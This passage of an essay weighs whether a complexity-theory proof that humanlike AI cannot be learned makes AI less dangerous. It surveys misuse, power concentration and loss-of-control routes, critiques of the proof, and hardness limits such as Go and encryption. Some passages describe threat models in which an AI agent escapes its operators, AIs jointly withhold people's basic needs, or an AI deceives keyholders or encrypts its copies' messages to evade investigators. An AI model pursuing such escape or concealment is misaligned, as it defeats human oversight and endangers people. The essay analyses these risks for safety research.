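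A machine that could predict humans in every situation could also imitate them, so a proof that such imitation cannot be learned also rules out learning to predict so broadly, but it does not rule out narrower predictors. Influencing people usually requires much less than general prediction, because whoever wants the influence can choose the situation. Suppose a fraudulent message fools one reader in a thousand. A machine that sends it to ten million people will fool ten thousand of them without being able to say in advance which ones. Richards and colleagues compare manipulation by AI with phishing, the fake emails that trick people into giving away passwords, and propose training and software as a defence against both. The comparison is a good one because phishing works by repeating a few tricks. Ruling a country would take far more than this, but it might be enough to recruit some helpers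 or obtain some passwords.

A machine with no common sense at all can cause a catastrophe without ruling anyone, if people have connected it to powerful enough weapons. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example as part of a system for launching nuclear weapons, and they think such accidents are more likely with "flawed, not-so-intelligent" systems. They mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which is little more than a list of conditions stored on tape. Nielsen adds a real case, the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which was designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead.

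Extinctions do not always have an intelligent cause. Richards and colleagues cite the Late Devonian, when plants spread quickly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues use this example to argue against the idea that intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, but it counts equally against the premise that something would have to think like a human to destroy humanity.

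The point about supplies is the strongest part of the opposing case, and it does not depend on the theorem. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed engineers would soon stop running. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would therefore protect us, but this assumes that it would understand its dependence on people. A machine without common sense, the kind that van Rooij and colleagues expect, might not understand this, so a reader cannot be fully reassured by both arguments at once. Dependence is also weak protection, since people know that they need plants for oxygen and have still cleared many forests.

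The opportunities to intervene may also be harder to use than they look. Nielsen suggests that it would be hard to turn off Facebook or X even if we found that they did more harm than good, because too many people and businesses rely on them and powerful interests would resist. He expects the same to happen with AI agents, which companies have strong reasons to make more independent. A factory owner deciding whether to automate one more production line is unlikely to see the decision as a chance to reduce the risk to humanity.

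Grace observes that a perfect goal-directed agent would consistently choose the best available action for its goal, but calculating that action is intractable, so every real agent, including every human, is at best what she calls a pseudo-agent. Imperfect planning therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI is safe, since people plan imperfectly and some have still conquered countries. Grace uses the idea mainly as a reason for reassurance. A pseudo-agent may tend towards some outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about, so we cannot assume that an AI with an unfortunate goal will always try to seize power to achieve it.

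These answers leave one scenario in which an AI may have to be humanlike, or close to it. In this scenario, the AI acts alone against alert opponents and keeps control of humanity for many years. Most of the other ways AI could cause a catastrophe don't require it to be that humanlike.

### Five routes to harm

The routes differ in what the machine has to do and in what people contribute.

| Route | What the machine must do | What people may supply | Dependence on human-likeness |
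|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in biology or cyber attack | Solve technical problems | Motive, judgement, equipment | Low |
| Automated AI research | Find changes that improve AI systems | Goals, computing power | Low for measurable tasks, disputed for new ideas |
| Concentration of power | Do work that once needed many willing people | Ambition and political skill | Low to moderate |
| Replacement of workers | Do a job well enough, or cheaply enough | The decision to replace | Varies with the job |
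| Loss of control of agents | Pursue a goal against its operators' wishes | Access to tools and networks | Low for a brief escape, perhaps high for lasting rule |

#### Misuse

Misuse is the clearest case because a person can supply the intent while the AI supplies the technical skill. Nielsen discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific expertise. Its leaders first predicted the apocalypse and then tried to cause it. They made the nerve gas sarin, and by one historian's account the police found enough to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Its members could already think like humans, but they lacked the technical skill to carry out their plans. Nielsen fears that AI will "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

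Nielsen's critics reply that societies can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and watch dangerous groups, and would have AI to help them. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response and expects it to work well in the short term. But he doubts that institutions can keep up if a technology arrives suddenly, and he notes that defence can be much harder than attack. Nielsen and his critics disagree about how quickly dangerous knowledge will spread and how well governments will respond, and neither side's argument depends on how humanlike the AI is.

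An AI system also doesn't have to be humanlike to carry out a cyber attack, because it can find flaws in software without thinking like a human programmer. Being humanlike helps when the attack involves deceiving employees, for instance by imitating a colleague on the phone, but the system then has to be convincing only for the length of the call.

#### Automated AI research

If AI systems could do the research that improves AI, each generation might help build a better one. Swoboda and colleagues trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who described in 1965 how a machine could improve its own intelligence faster and faster. Much of the research that improves AI has measurable aims, such as making a program run faster or raising a test score, and a strange method that achieves them is as good as a familiar one.

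Some researchers doubt that the rest of the work can be automated. Van Rooij and colleagues write that there is no way to automate "either the creation of minds or the explanation of minds". *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which presents AI as far more dangerous, claims that automating research is impossible for any system short of AGI. If they are right, this route depends on abilities close to the ones in the theorem. But faster progress on the measurable part alone could make the other dangers arrive sooner, even if people still choose what to study.

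#### Concentration of power

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. Machines that did their work would remove this limit on a ruler's power. *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode with Malo Bourgon of MIRI, is about systems that could outperform all humans at every cognitive task. One question in its introduction is why such systems would bring an unprecedented concentration of power to whoever controlled them. Less capable systems could also concentrate power if, for example, they were good at surveillance.

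This route weakens the opposing case more than any other. Lasting control over people may well require a deep understanding of them, as that case argues, but a human ruler already has that understanding. The machine would only need to be obedient and good at its assigned work, and people could permanently lose their freedom to the ruler who used it.

#### Replacement of workers

A machine can take over a job without doing it the way a person did, as combine harvesters took over much of the work of farm labourers. Human-likeness matters more in jobs such as nursing or teaching, where people partly want another person. Even there, an employer may accept a worse service because it costs less. A machine that fails to match people can also make working lives worse, as with the hidden workers van Rooij and colleagues describe. These harms are serious but different in kind from extinction, and they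 become catastrophic mainly if they leave most people without income or influence.

#### Loss of control

An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or sending messages. It may need only technical skill and a poorly secured network to escape its operators' control for a while. Staying free after people have noticed, and then gaining power over them, would require it to cope with determined and inventive opponents. The argument from domain-general thought is strongest for this later stage.

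How hard it would be for AI systems to do serious harm depends on how much control people have already given them. A reader replying to Nielsen describes a future in which AI systems control most infrastructure and many physical robots, and one day cooperate to deprive people of basic needs. The systems would have to be widely deployed and act together, but they would not need a new weapon or great insight into human psychology. Richards and colleagues would say that such a future is far off and that people would have many chances to avoid it. That objection is about how much power people will give to machines, and people can give power to a machine that isn't humanlike.

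### An illustrative calculation

We can put the effect of the proof into numbers, as long as nobody mistakes them for estimates. Let the probability that someone builds humanlike AI be 0.5. Let the probability of a catastrophe be 0.10 if humanlike AI comes and 0.04 if it does not, since other kinds of AI could still cause one. The total probability of a catastrophe is then

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07

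Now suppose the proof convinces us that humanlike AI will not come. Its probability falls from 0.5 to 0, and the total risk becomes 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.04. That is a large improvement, a drop of 0.03 or about 43%, but a 4% chance of catastrophe would still justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

If humanlike AI does not come, the 4% risk for a world without it applies in full, so the total risk is 0.04. A common mistake is to subtract the whole 0.05 that came from humanlike AI and conclude that 0.02 remains. That figure is too low because it still treats the world without humanlike AI as one of two possibilities.

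If the probability of humanlike AI is p, and the probability of a catastrophe is a with humanlike AI and b without it, the total probability of a catastrophe is pa + (1 − p)b. Ruling out humanlike AI changes the total to b, a reduction of p(a − b). With p at 0.5 and a at 0.10, the reduction is 0.05 if b is 0, but there is no reduction if b is also 0.10.

| Risk without humanlike AI (b) | Total before the proof | Total after | Share of the risk removed |
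|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 82% |
| 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 43% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |

The first row expresses the premise that dangerous AI must be humanlike as a number. Someone who thinks only a machine with open-ended human thought could cause a catastrophe should set b near zero, and will find the proof very reassuring. The proof will offer little reassurance to people who worry mainly about misuse or about human rulers with obedient machines, because they should set b close to a.

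Doubt about the proof reduces the effect further. A reader who is only partly convinced might lower p from 0.5 to 0.25 and leave the other two numbers unchanged. The total would then be 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.055, about a fifth less than before.

The calculation also treats b as fixed, which it may not be. If the reasoning behind the theorem also showed that machines cannot learn to find software flaws or plan an attack, b would fall too, and the proof would be much more reassuring than the example suggests.

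## Does the proof show that dangerous capabilities cannot be learned?

Most routes to catastrophe do not seem to require humanlike AI, so the proof offers limited reassurance if the argument for safety depends on the premise that dangerous AI must be humanlike. But someone might try to apply the reasoning behind the Ingenia theorem directly to dangerous capabilities. If it showed that no method can learn to find flaws in software, design a pathogen or plan an attack, AI of every kind would be less dangerous.

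### What the test rewards

The test in AI-by-Learning measures likeness to people and ignores what the behaviour achieves.

Suppose a program has 16 possible actions in every situation, and a human might take any of 4 of them. A program that picks at random will choose a humanlike action a quarter of the time, so chance is 0.25. A system that breaks into every computer it attacks but chooses a humanlike action in only a quarter of situations also scores 0.25, so it fails. The table compares this system with others, using invented numbers and a required margin of 0.0001.

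| System | Attacks that succeed | Humanlike actions | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | almost none | 25% | No |
| Skilled, with unusual methods | 100% | 25% | No |
| Skilled, with methods no human would use | 100% | 0% | No |
| Copies a beginner who usually gives up | 2% | 100% | Yes |

The copy of the beginner gets full marks because giving up is a very human thing to do.

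The theorem may still have some bearing on skill. People are good at many things, and a system that is good at the same things will often agree with them. For example, 17 + 25 has only one right answer, and a human might well give it. Suppose the skilled system does what a sensible person would do in just 1% of situations, and agrees with people at the chance rate of 0.25 in the other 99%. It then scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2575, which is above the 0.2501 it needs.

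The standard, beating chance at behaving like a human, is so low that nearly any system with a broad range of ordinary skills would meet it. If the theorem ruled out every learned system that meets this standard, it would rule out these broadly skilled systems too. It would not rule out a specialised system with odd methods, but it would probably rule out a machine that could run a country. Whether the proof shows that dangerous capabilities cannot be learned therefore depends largely on whether the theorem holds for the behaviour of actual humans.

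### Training for results

Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use any method to produce her program, including ones other than machine learning, but they do not let her change what counts as success.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, shows what can happen when engineers do change it. Earlier versions had learned partly from games between people. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself, at first more or less at random. For each position, a neural network produced a probability for every move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used the network to explore possible continuations, and usually found better moves than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result of the game. Each improvement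 in the network made the next searches better. After three days and nearly five million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

DeepMind's researchers also trained a similar network to predict human players' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it was much worse at Go. AlphaGo Zero still agreed with the professionals about half the time, which is far above chance on a board with 361 points, even though nobody had trained it to. Skill and human-likeness overlap in Go, but training for skill produced a stronger player than training to imitate humans.

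AlphaGo Zero had another advantage over Dr. Ingenia, because it could try a move and find out whether it won. The formal problem gives her samples of what people do, and experiments can supply information that no record of human behaviour contains. But Go is unusually convenient for experiments, because the rules are complete, the winner is always clear, and a computer can play millions of games without acting in the outside world. AlphaGo Zero also didn't have to play perfectly, and perfect play may be beyond any fast method.

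Companies now train language models on similar lines, using tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a clear account of the method in its January 2025 report on the model R1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a simple program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets the score

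(r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 out of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual step of showing the model worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages.

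DeepSeek built R1-Zero from a model it had already trained to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. That task is close to AI-by-Learning, so a defender of the theorem can fairly object that R1-Zero depended on it. But the later training only needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. It can reinforce a single right answer out of 16, although the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean.

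Training for results can therefore stall on a task that is far beyond the model, and it also needs a reliable way to check the results. A system that looks for software flaws can often check a suspected flaw by crashing the software, but checking a new pathogen requires a laboratory.

### Problem-solving and reasoning

The theorem might also imply limits on dangerous capabilities, because van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to what they call substantive cognitive capacities, including problem-solving, reasoning and language. They don't mention attacks, but a system that could not reason or solve problems would be bad at planning one.

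Van Rooij and colleagues argue that each capacity, such as reasoning, has to work in an unlimited range of situations, so a model of it must meet the same minimal conditions as a model of the whole mind. But an unlimited range doesn't by itself make something hard to learn. Addition has an unlimited range, since there is no largest number, and children learn a method that works for all of it. To show that reasoning is hard to learn, someone would have to prove that a fast way of learning how people reason would also solve a problem known to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues give no separate proof of this kind for reasoning, so their claim about single capacities can be no stronger than their proof for AI-by-Learning.

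The extension also keeps the original target, which is similarity to humans. Under the theorem's test, a program would get credit for common fallacies, because people commit them, and no credit for a valid proof that no human would think of. An attacker would want a program that avoids the fallacies and can find such proofs.

In the preprint of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest also distinguish capacities from tasks, and this distinction makes the extension less relevant to danger. Psychologists study a capacity such as decision-making by giving people tasks, but van Rooij and Guest deny that tasks correspond to capacities in any straightforward way, so a program that performs the tasks is not yet a theory of the capacity. Similarly, they note that tide tables predict the tides quite precisely without explaining them. A commander planning a landing needs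 only the table, though a scientist would want the explanation too. The AI companies' thresholds describe tasks, such as automating an attack on a well-defended target. A system that did this would cross the threshold even if van Rooij and Guest were right that it had no capacity for reasoning.

They also claim that models that work in toy scenarios cannot scale up to real-world complexity. This claim matters more, because a system that finds flaws only in toy programs is not dangerous. But for machine learning, their support for it is the Ingenia theorem, so the claim depends on what that theorem proves.

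### The substitution argument

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol 𝒟 for two different things. When they introduce the problem, 𝒟 is the distribution of situations and human behaviours, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly.

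The proof assumes that some fast method M can learn humanlike behaviour. It then derives a contradiction by giving M samples from Perfect-vs-Chance instead of human data, which would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. But the proof assumed only that M works on human behaviour, and these samples are not human behaviour, so M may be useless on them. The switch is valid if M works on every distribution, and in their appendix van Rooij and colleagues do require it to work "regardless of the distribution". However, such a learner is far more powerful than an engineer would need to build humanlike AI. The proof shows that this more powerful learner does not exist, but it does not rule out one that works only on human behaviour.

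Suppose some people respond to every situation by nodding. Learning to imitate them is easy, since a program only has to nod every time. Yet if we replace "human" with "nodding people" in the proof, the argument works just as well as before, and it leads to the conclusion that no fast method can learn to imitate them.

Guerzhoy makes the substitution with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Let the situations be photographs and the behaviours be labels, and let M be a fast method for learning which label goes with which photograph. Every step of the proof still applies, so the proof implies that image recognition on ImageNet is intractable. But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network to do it well in 2012. The argument must therefore contain a mistake, and the mistake can't be an assumption about human beings,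 because the proof makes none.

Intractability is about what happens as situations grow, but ImageNet photographs and human situations both come in limited sizes. If a learner can succeed on photographs of ordinary size although the general problem is intractable, a learner might succeed on situations of ordinary human complexity for the same reason. Recognising photographs is not a domain-general capacity, but this does not defend the theorem, because the proof does not use domain-generality.

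Guerzhoy thinks learning is often possible because real distributions have structure. Natural images have a hierarchy of parts, and human chess moves follow the rules of chess, so we can exclude many distributions before seeing any data. Learners can take advantage of this through their inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. A convolutional network, for instance, detects the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that no learner is best for every possible problem, but an engineer needs only one that suits the problem at hand. Guerzhoy grants that we may never find a good inductive bias for learning human behaviour, but says that, to his knowledge, nobody has proved that we cannot.

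Guerzhoy also considers whether someone could repair the proof by focusing on a difficult part of human behaviour. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms have output that is very hard to predict. For example, no learner can predict text encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key that is used only once, without seeing the key. But he says this is neither a natural nor an interesting learning problem. He also doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since working memory is limited. If they use pen and paper, their written steps might make the learning easier. A successful repair would need an unlearnable part of human behaviour that was interesting in its own right. It would make AI safer only if an attacker also needed that behaviour.

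### From photographs to software flaws

Guerzhoy does not discuss cyber attacks, but the substitution works for them too. Each situation becomes a piece of software, each behaviour becomes a claim about where that software has a flaw, and the appropriate behaviours are the true claims. If a fast method could learn this task for every distribution, we could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and reach the same contradiction. Learning to find flaws in software is therefore intractable in the same sense as AI-by-Learning. We could make the same argument about planning attacks or writing fraudulent emails.

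This would extend the proof to dangerous capabilities without any premise about human-likeness, but whether that is good news depends on what 𝒟 means.

If 𝒟 can be any distribution, the theorem covers dangerous skills, but only in the worst case. It shows that no single fast method can learn every distribution that a short program could predict. The theorem covers labelling photographs and predicting Go moves in the same way, and machines have learned to do both. It gives no reason to think that finding flaws will be harder for machines to learn than those tasks were.

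If 𝒟 is the distribution of actual human behaviour, the theorem is about what van Rooij and colleagues care about, but they have not proved it. It would also not be about dangerous skills such as finding flaws in the world's software, because those flaws follow a different distribution. A valid proof for human behaviour would still be evidence against a machine that could outwit people in every area of life, because broadly skilled systems tend to agree with people more often than chance. It would not be evidence against a machine that specialises in finding software flaws.

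Someone may yet prove that learning is hard for a class of distributions that is much narrower than all distributions but still includes human behaviour. Guerzhoy expects this to be difficult, because the proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. The proof would be relevant to cyber attacks only if the class also included the software that people use.

### The dispute since 2024

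Two web searches found no reply to Guerzhoy from van Rooij and colleagues, though the searches may have missed one. Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem in the preprint of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without citing Guerzhoy.

They could answer that engineers do not know the human distribution either. To guarantee that a method will produce humanlike AI, engineers would have to show that it works for every distribution that might be the human one, and no fast method does. This is a reasonable reply to someone who says that AGI is inevitable, but it shows only that success is not guaranteed. A government worried about cyber attacks would want to know that success is unlikely.

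Guerzhoy lists his critique as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In a workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) says the proof does establish that, under standard assumptions, there are functions that systems like language models cannot learn, even though a computer can quickly produce samples of them. In the earlier critique, he had called the existence of unlearnable functions well known, citing a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

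The workshop paper sorts doubts about language models into five kinds. A sceptic may think that human-level language is uncomputable, that it is computable but intractable, that no model can learn it from a feasible amount of data, that the models lack the capacity to represent it, or that it is not a computational process. Guerzhoy counts the Ingenia theorem as a claim about learning, along with a surprising number of less formal objections, such as the objection that language models have no model of the world. He thinks even the objections he can state precisely are far from being proved, usually because cognitive science is not advanced enough or because a problem's worst-case difficulty does not show how hard it is on average.

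Guerzhoy also makes a bolder argument from the fact that humans exist. If humans are physical organisms that arose through a physical process, then a physical process has already produced human-level language. Someone who thinks that no physical process could do this tractably must believe either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would rather believe that P equals NP, although most complexity theorists think it does not.

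This argument is less convincing than the substitution, because evolution produced minds of roughly one size, over billions of years, and we can't infer from one success how the difficulty grows with size. Evolution is still a good example of training for results, because it had no human behaviour to copy and favoured whatever left more descendants.

### Growth and actual size

An intractability result describes how the work of learning grows as n, the size of the situations, increases, but harm happens at a particular size. Suppose, for illustration, that the best way to learn a dangerous skill takes 2^(n/100) steps, and that a computer performs a billion steps a second.

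| Size of the situations (n) | Steps needed | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 bits | about 10^9 | 1 second |
| 6,000 bits | about 10^18 | 37 years |
| 10,000 bits | about 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

The task is intractable in every row, but how much this protects us depends on the size of the situations an attacker needs to handle. If they are 10,000 bits, we are safe. At 3,000 bits we have no protection, and at 6,000 it depends on the attacker's budget, since a thousand computers that shared the work perfectly would need about two weeks. Conversely, a task that takes n^50 steps is tractable by definition, but when n is 100 it takes 10^100 steps, which nobody will ever complete.

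*Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly criticizes arguments based on how fast the required computation grows with problem size. These arguments leave out constant factors, the possibility of adding more computing power, and how much someone might gain from being only slightly more intelligent than a rival. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) uses "Optiland" for a world in which AI and other advances bring most of the good consequences of P = NP while codes remain unbreakable. According to the post, we are already getting these benefits, although nobody has found a fast method for NP-hard problems.

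For software, it isn't obvious whether the size that matters is that of the whole program or only the part containing the flaw. A program of a million characters takes up about eight million bits, but many flaws are confined to a few lines. An attacker who can pick out the suspicious parts may never have to deal with the whole program at once. The full size may still matter for flaws that depend on how distant parts of a system interact.

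A capability also has to be learned only once. The theorem is about how hard it is to find the right program, not how hard it is to run it. If a company spent a year and a billion dollars training a system that could find serious flaws, anyone who stole the system could use it without repeating the training.

### Three hundred tries

Van Rooij and colleagues expect learned systems to be wrong in an enormous number of situations. But a system that fails nearly all the time can still be dangerous if each failure takes little time or money and someone can recognise a success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

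If each attempt has a probability p of success, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That is 3,000 attempts if p is one in a thousand, and 3 million if p is one in a million, which may still be feasible for a computer. If p is 1 in 2^100, repetition would take too many attempts to help.

Real attempts are seldom fully independent. A system that misses a flaw because it doesn't understand some part of the software may miss it 300 times in a row. Suppose it has a 2% chance per attempt on half of all targets and no chance on the rest. The average is still 1%, but 300 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only about a 50% chance of success. This helps the owner of a particular computer, which may be in the half that the system can't break into, but a criminal who doesn't care which computers to attack will move on to the next target.

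The consequences of failed attempts also vary. Someone who has a copy of the software can search it for flaws at home without anyone noticing the failures, but repeated attempts to break into a live network may alert the people who run it. Defenders can also make 300 attempts on their own software and repair the flaws they find. Whether the repairs come in time depends on how quickly people install them, which we can't predict from a theorem about learning.

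### What a theorem about danger would need

*10 quick takes about AGI* includes the complaint that claims of intractability tend to miss out a step, the one that explains why they limit what a human or an AI can do. For finding flaws in software, a theorem that included this step might look something like this:

For every method that takes at most T steps, Pr[the method finds a flaw in x that passes the check C] ≤ p

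Here x is drawn from the distribution of software that people actually use, and C tests whether the flaw lets an attacker in. Success depends on the result, so human-likeness doesn't matter. T has to be a specific number, larger than the computing time available to any attacker, because a "more than polynomial" time could be one second or 40 trillion years.

The probability p that a single attempt succeeds would have to be tiny. If an attacker makes N attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most N × p, even if the attempts are not independent. With p at one in a billion, a million attempts have at most a 0.1% chance of success. With p at 1%, this upper limit reaches 100% after 100 attempts, so it no longer rules anything out. A worst-case result is much weaker than a proof that p is tiny, because it is compatible with a p close to 1. It requires only that some software be hard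 to attack, and an attacker can choose other software.

The theorem would also have to state what the method may start with. An attacker could begin with an existing language model, a library of known flaws, a copy of the target and a skilled human helper. If the software is already in use, a claim that every method fails would be false, because some short program prints a list of the software's flaws, even if nobody knows which program that is. Cryptographers avoid this problem by having a computer choose each secret key at random, so that no program can contain the answer in advance. But programmers do not write software at random, and nobody has an exact description of the distribution it comes from.

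The Ingenia theorem gives no value for T or p and does not describe any real software. Even a theorem that did both would cover only one way of breaking into a computer. An attacker who could not find a flaw in the software might send its user a fraudulent email instead.

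## Do other limits from complexity theory make AI less dangerous?

The Ingenia theorem is about learning to behave like a human. Complexity theorists have also proved or conjectured limits that apply to any machine, and some people hope these will protect us even if how dangerous a machine is has nothing to do with how humanlike it is. If a machine could take over the world only by solving a problem that nothing can solve in time, it would fail however intelligent it was. The limits might apply to the tasks a dangerous machine has to perform, to designing a more intelligent machine, or to learning itself.

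### Hard problems as barriers

Keith Adams argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that hard tasks would limit even a superintelligence. He helped start FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, and co-founded Pebblebed, a venture capital firm that invests in technical start-ups, so he may have a financial interest in the AI research that he does not want governments to halt.

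Adams complains that people who fear superintelligence imagine a machine with almost unlimited computing power and then discuss whether it could seize the power grid. He says that "intelligence" has no technical meaning that would let anyone prove theorems about it. (Legg and Hutter proposed a formula for intelligence, but nobody can calculate its value.) Hardness does have a technical meaning, and a result about a hard problem applies to every solver, however clever. Adams concludes that engineers who want to confine an AI should build the barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do in designing codes. Even if nobody does this, he expects a superintelligence to face many hard problems that arise naturally, as we do.

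His examples are satisfiability, the travelling salesman problem, and packing a bag with the most valuable items possible within a weight limit. All three are NP-hard, but people solve large cases of them every day. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, mentions an exact solution to a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

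Gwern gives much the same explanation as *10 quick takes about AGI*. A hardness proof doesn't rule out methods that work on typical cases or get close to the best answer, and sometimes people can change the problem instead. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a person, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it.

Protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes up its shape, shows how misleading a hardness result can be. The writer Ramez Naam used it as an example of a task whose difficulty would hold back AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI*, one participant points out that DeepMind has since released predicted structures for 200 million proteins, using its program AlphaFold 2. The same participant had claimed that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about what an AI can do, but withdrew this after others objected that sorting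 a list is easy in theory and in practice, and that simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. So a hardness result is a reason to expect difficulty, but we still have to look at the cases that matter.

### Go

The board game Go is a good test because theorists have proved that it is hard and machines play it very well. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The standard board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 or about 10^172 arrangements. Complexity theorists study how the work grows with the size of a problem, so they consider boards of n × n points instead of a single size.

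According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved that Go on such boards is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. J. M. Robson then proved that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. These problems provably have no polynomial-time method, so Robson's result doesn't rest on the unproven assumption that P and NP are different. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) finds that one version of the game under Chinese rules is complete for exponential space, a class that includes every problem solvable in exponential time.

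Even small parts of Go are hard. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones across the board by repeatedly threatening to capture them. Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp showed that deciding whether a ladder ends in capture is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Yet beginners learn to read ladders in their heads, because the ladders in real games are usually simple.

Programs like AlphaGo Zero have not solved Go, but they play it far better than people do. Gwern writes that by 2018 even a human and a program working together did no better than the program alone. In 2023, though, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a leading program, with a trick that researchers had discovered by training another program to beat KataGo. That is a hopeful example for anyone who might have to resist an AI, but the weakness came from how KataGo had learned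 to play, not from Go being EXPTIME-complete.

In a 2016 Reddit discussion of Gwern's essay, lazygraduatestudent, a user who studies complexity theory, says that even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not work out who should win from a random Go position before the universe ended. The user adds that an AI may only need to beat humans decisively, which does not require perfect play, and that if the game is hard, humans cannot play it perfectly either.

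Gwern calls this a "cute reversal" that doesn't settle the matter. If a problem is equally hard for humans and machines, one could just as well conclude that they will do equally well at it. We know that machines are better at Go because they beat us, and we could not have predicted this from the game's complexity class. For the same reason, we cannot use complexity classes to work out how much better than humans it is possible to be at persuasion or military strategy.

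### Codes and weather

Encryption is the best example of a limit that should hold against AI. Reading a well-encrypted message without its key is like guessing the settings of 128 or 256 on-off switches. A code must be hard to break for almost every key, not just in the worst case, because one that resisted attack only for a few unusual keys would be useless. Nobody has proved that any such code is secure, but cryptographers have failed to break the best ones, and most expect a superintelligence to fail as well.

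Lazygraduatestudent suggests that people who knew the stakes could build devices that contain only a text editor and an encryption program, and connect them with a wire. A superintelligence could then read their messages only by breaking the code or getting at one of the devices. Gwern replies that getting at the devices is what spies do. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to install bugs and tapped the cables between Google's data centres. An AI could send a drone to listen to the keyboard. Lazygraduatestudent answers that an AI that needs a drone is not omnipotent, and that we would know what to guard.

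This makes Adams's proposal worth taking seriously for particular machines. If a weapon fires only when it receives an order with a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, an AI without the key should be unable to forge the order. It would have to deceive or rob someone who has the key, or find a mistake in the weapon's software. But an AI that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't need to forge or decrypt anything. Encryption would also protect an AI from us, because human investigators could not read messages that its copies encrypted.

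Long-range weather forecasting is hard for a different reason, which is that weather is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's conditions grow quickly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A machine that measured the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Lazygraduatestudent thinks it may be just as impossible to predict accurately how the world will react to a political manoeuvre.

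Gwern answers with a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A driver cannot predict where a car will be in a mile if nobody touches the wheel, but can keep it on the road by correcting each small drift. An AI might likewise watch what people do and adjust its plans. This would work less well if the AI had to act in secret or had only one chance. Lazygraduatestudent adds that control does not help with problems like solving Go, which are hard but not unstable.

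The difficulty of breaking encryption and predicting chaotic systems therefore makes it very implausible that a machine would become all-powerful as soon as someone switches it on, reading every secret and foreseeing every human reaction. But it does little to stop an attacker who steals passwords, tries several plans and abandons the ones that fail.

### Designing a more intelligent machine

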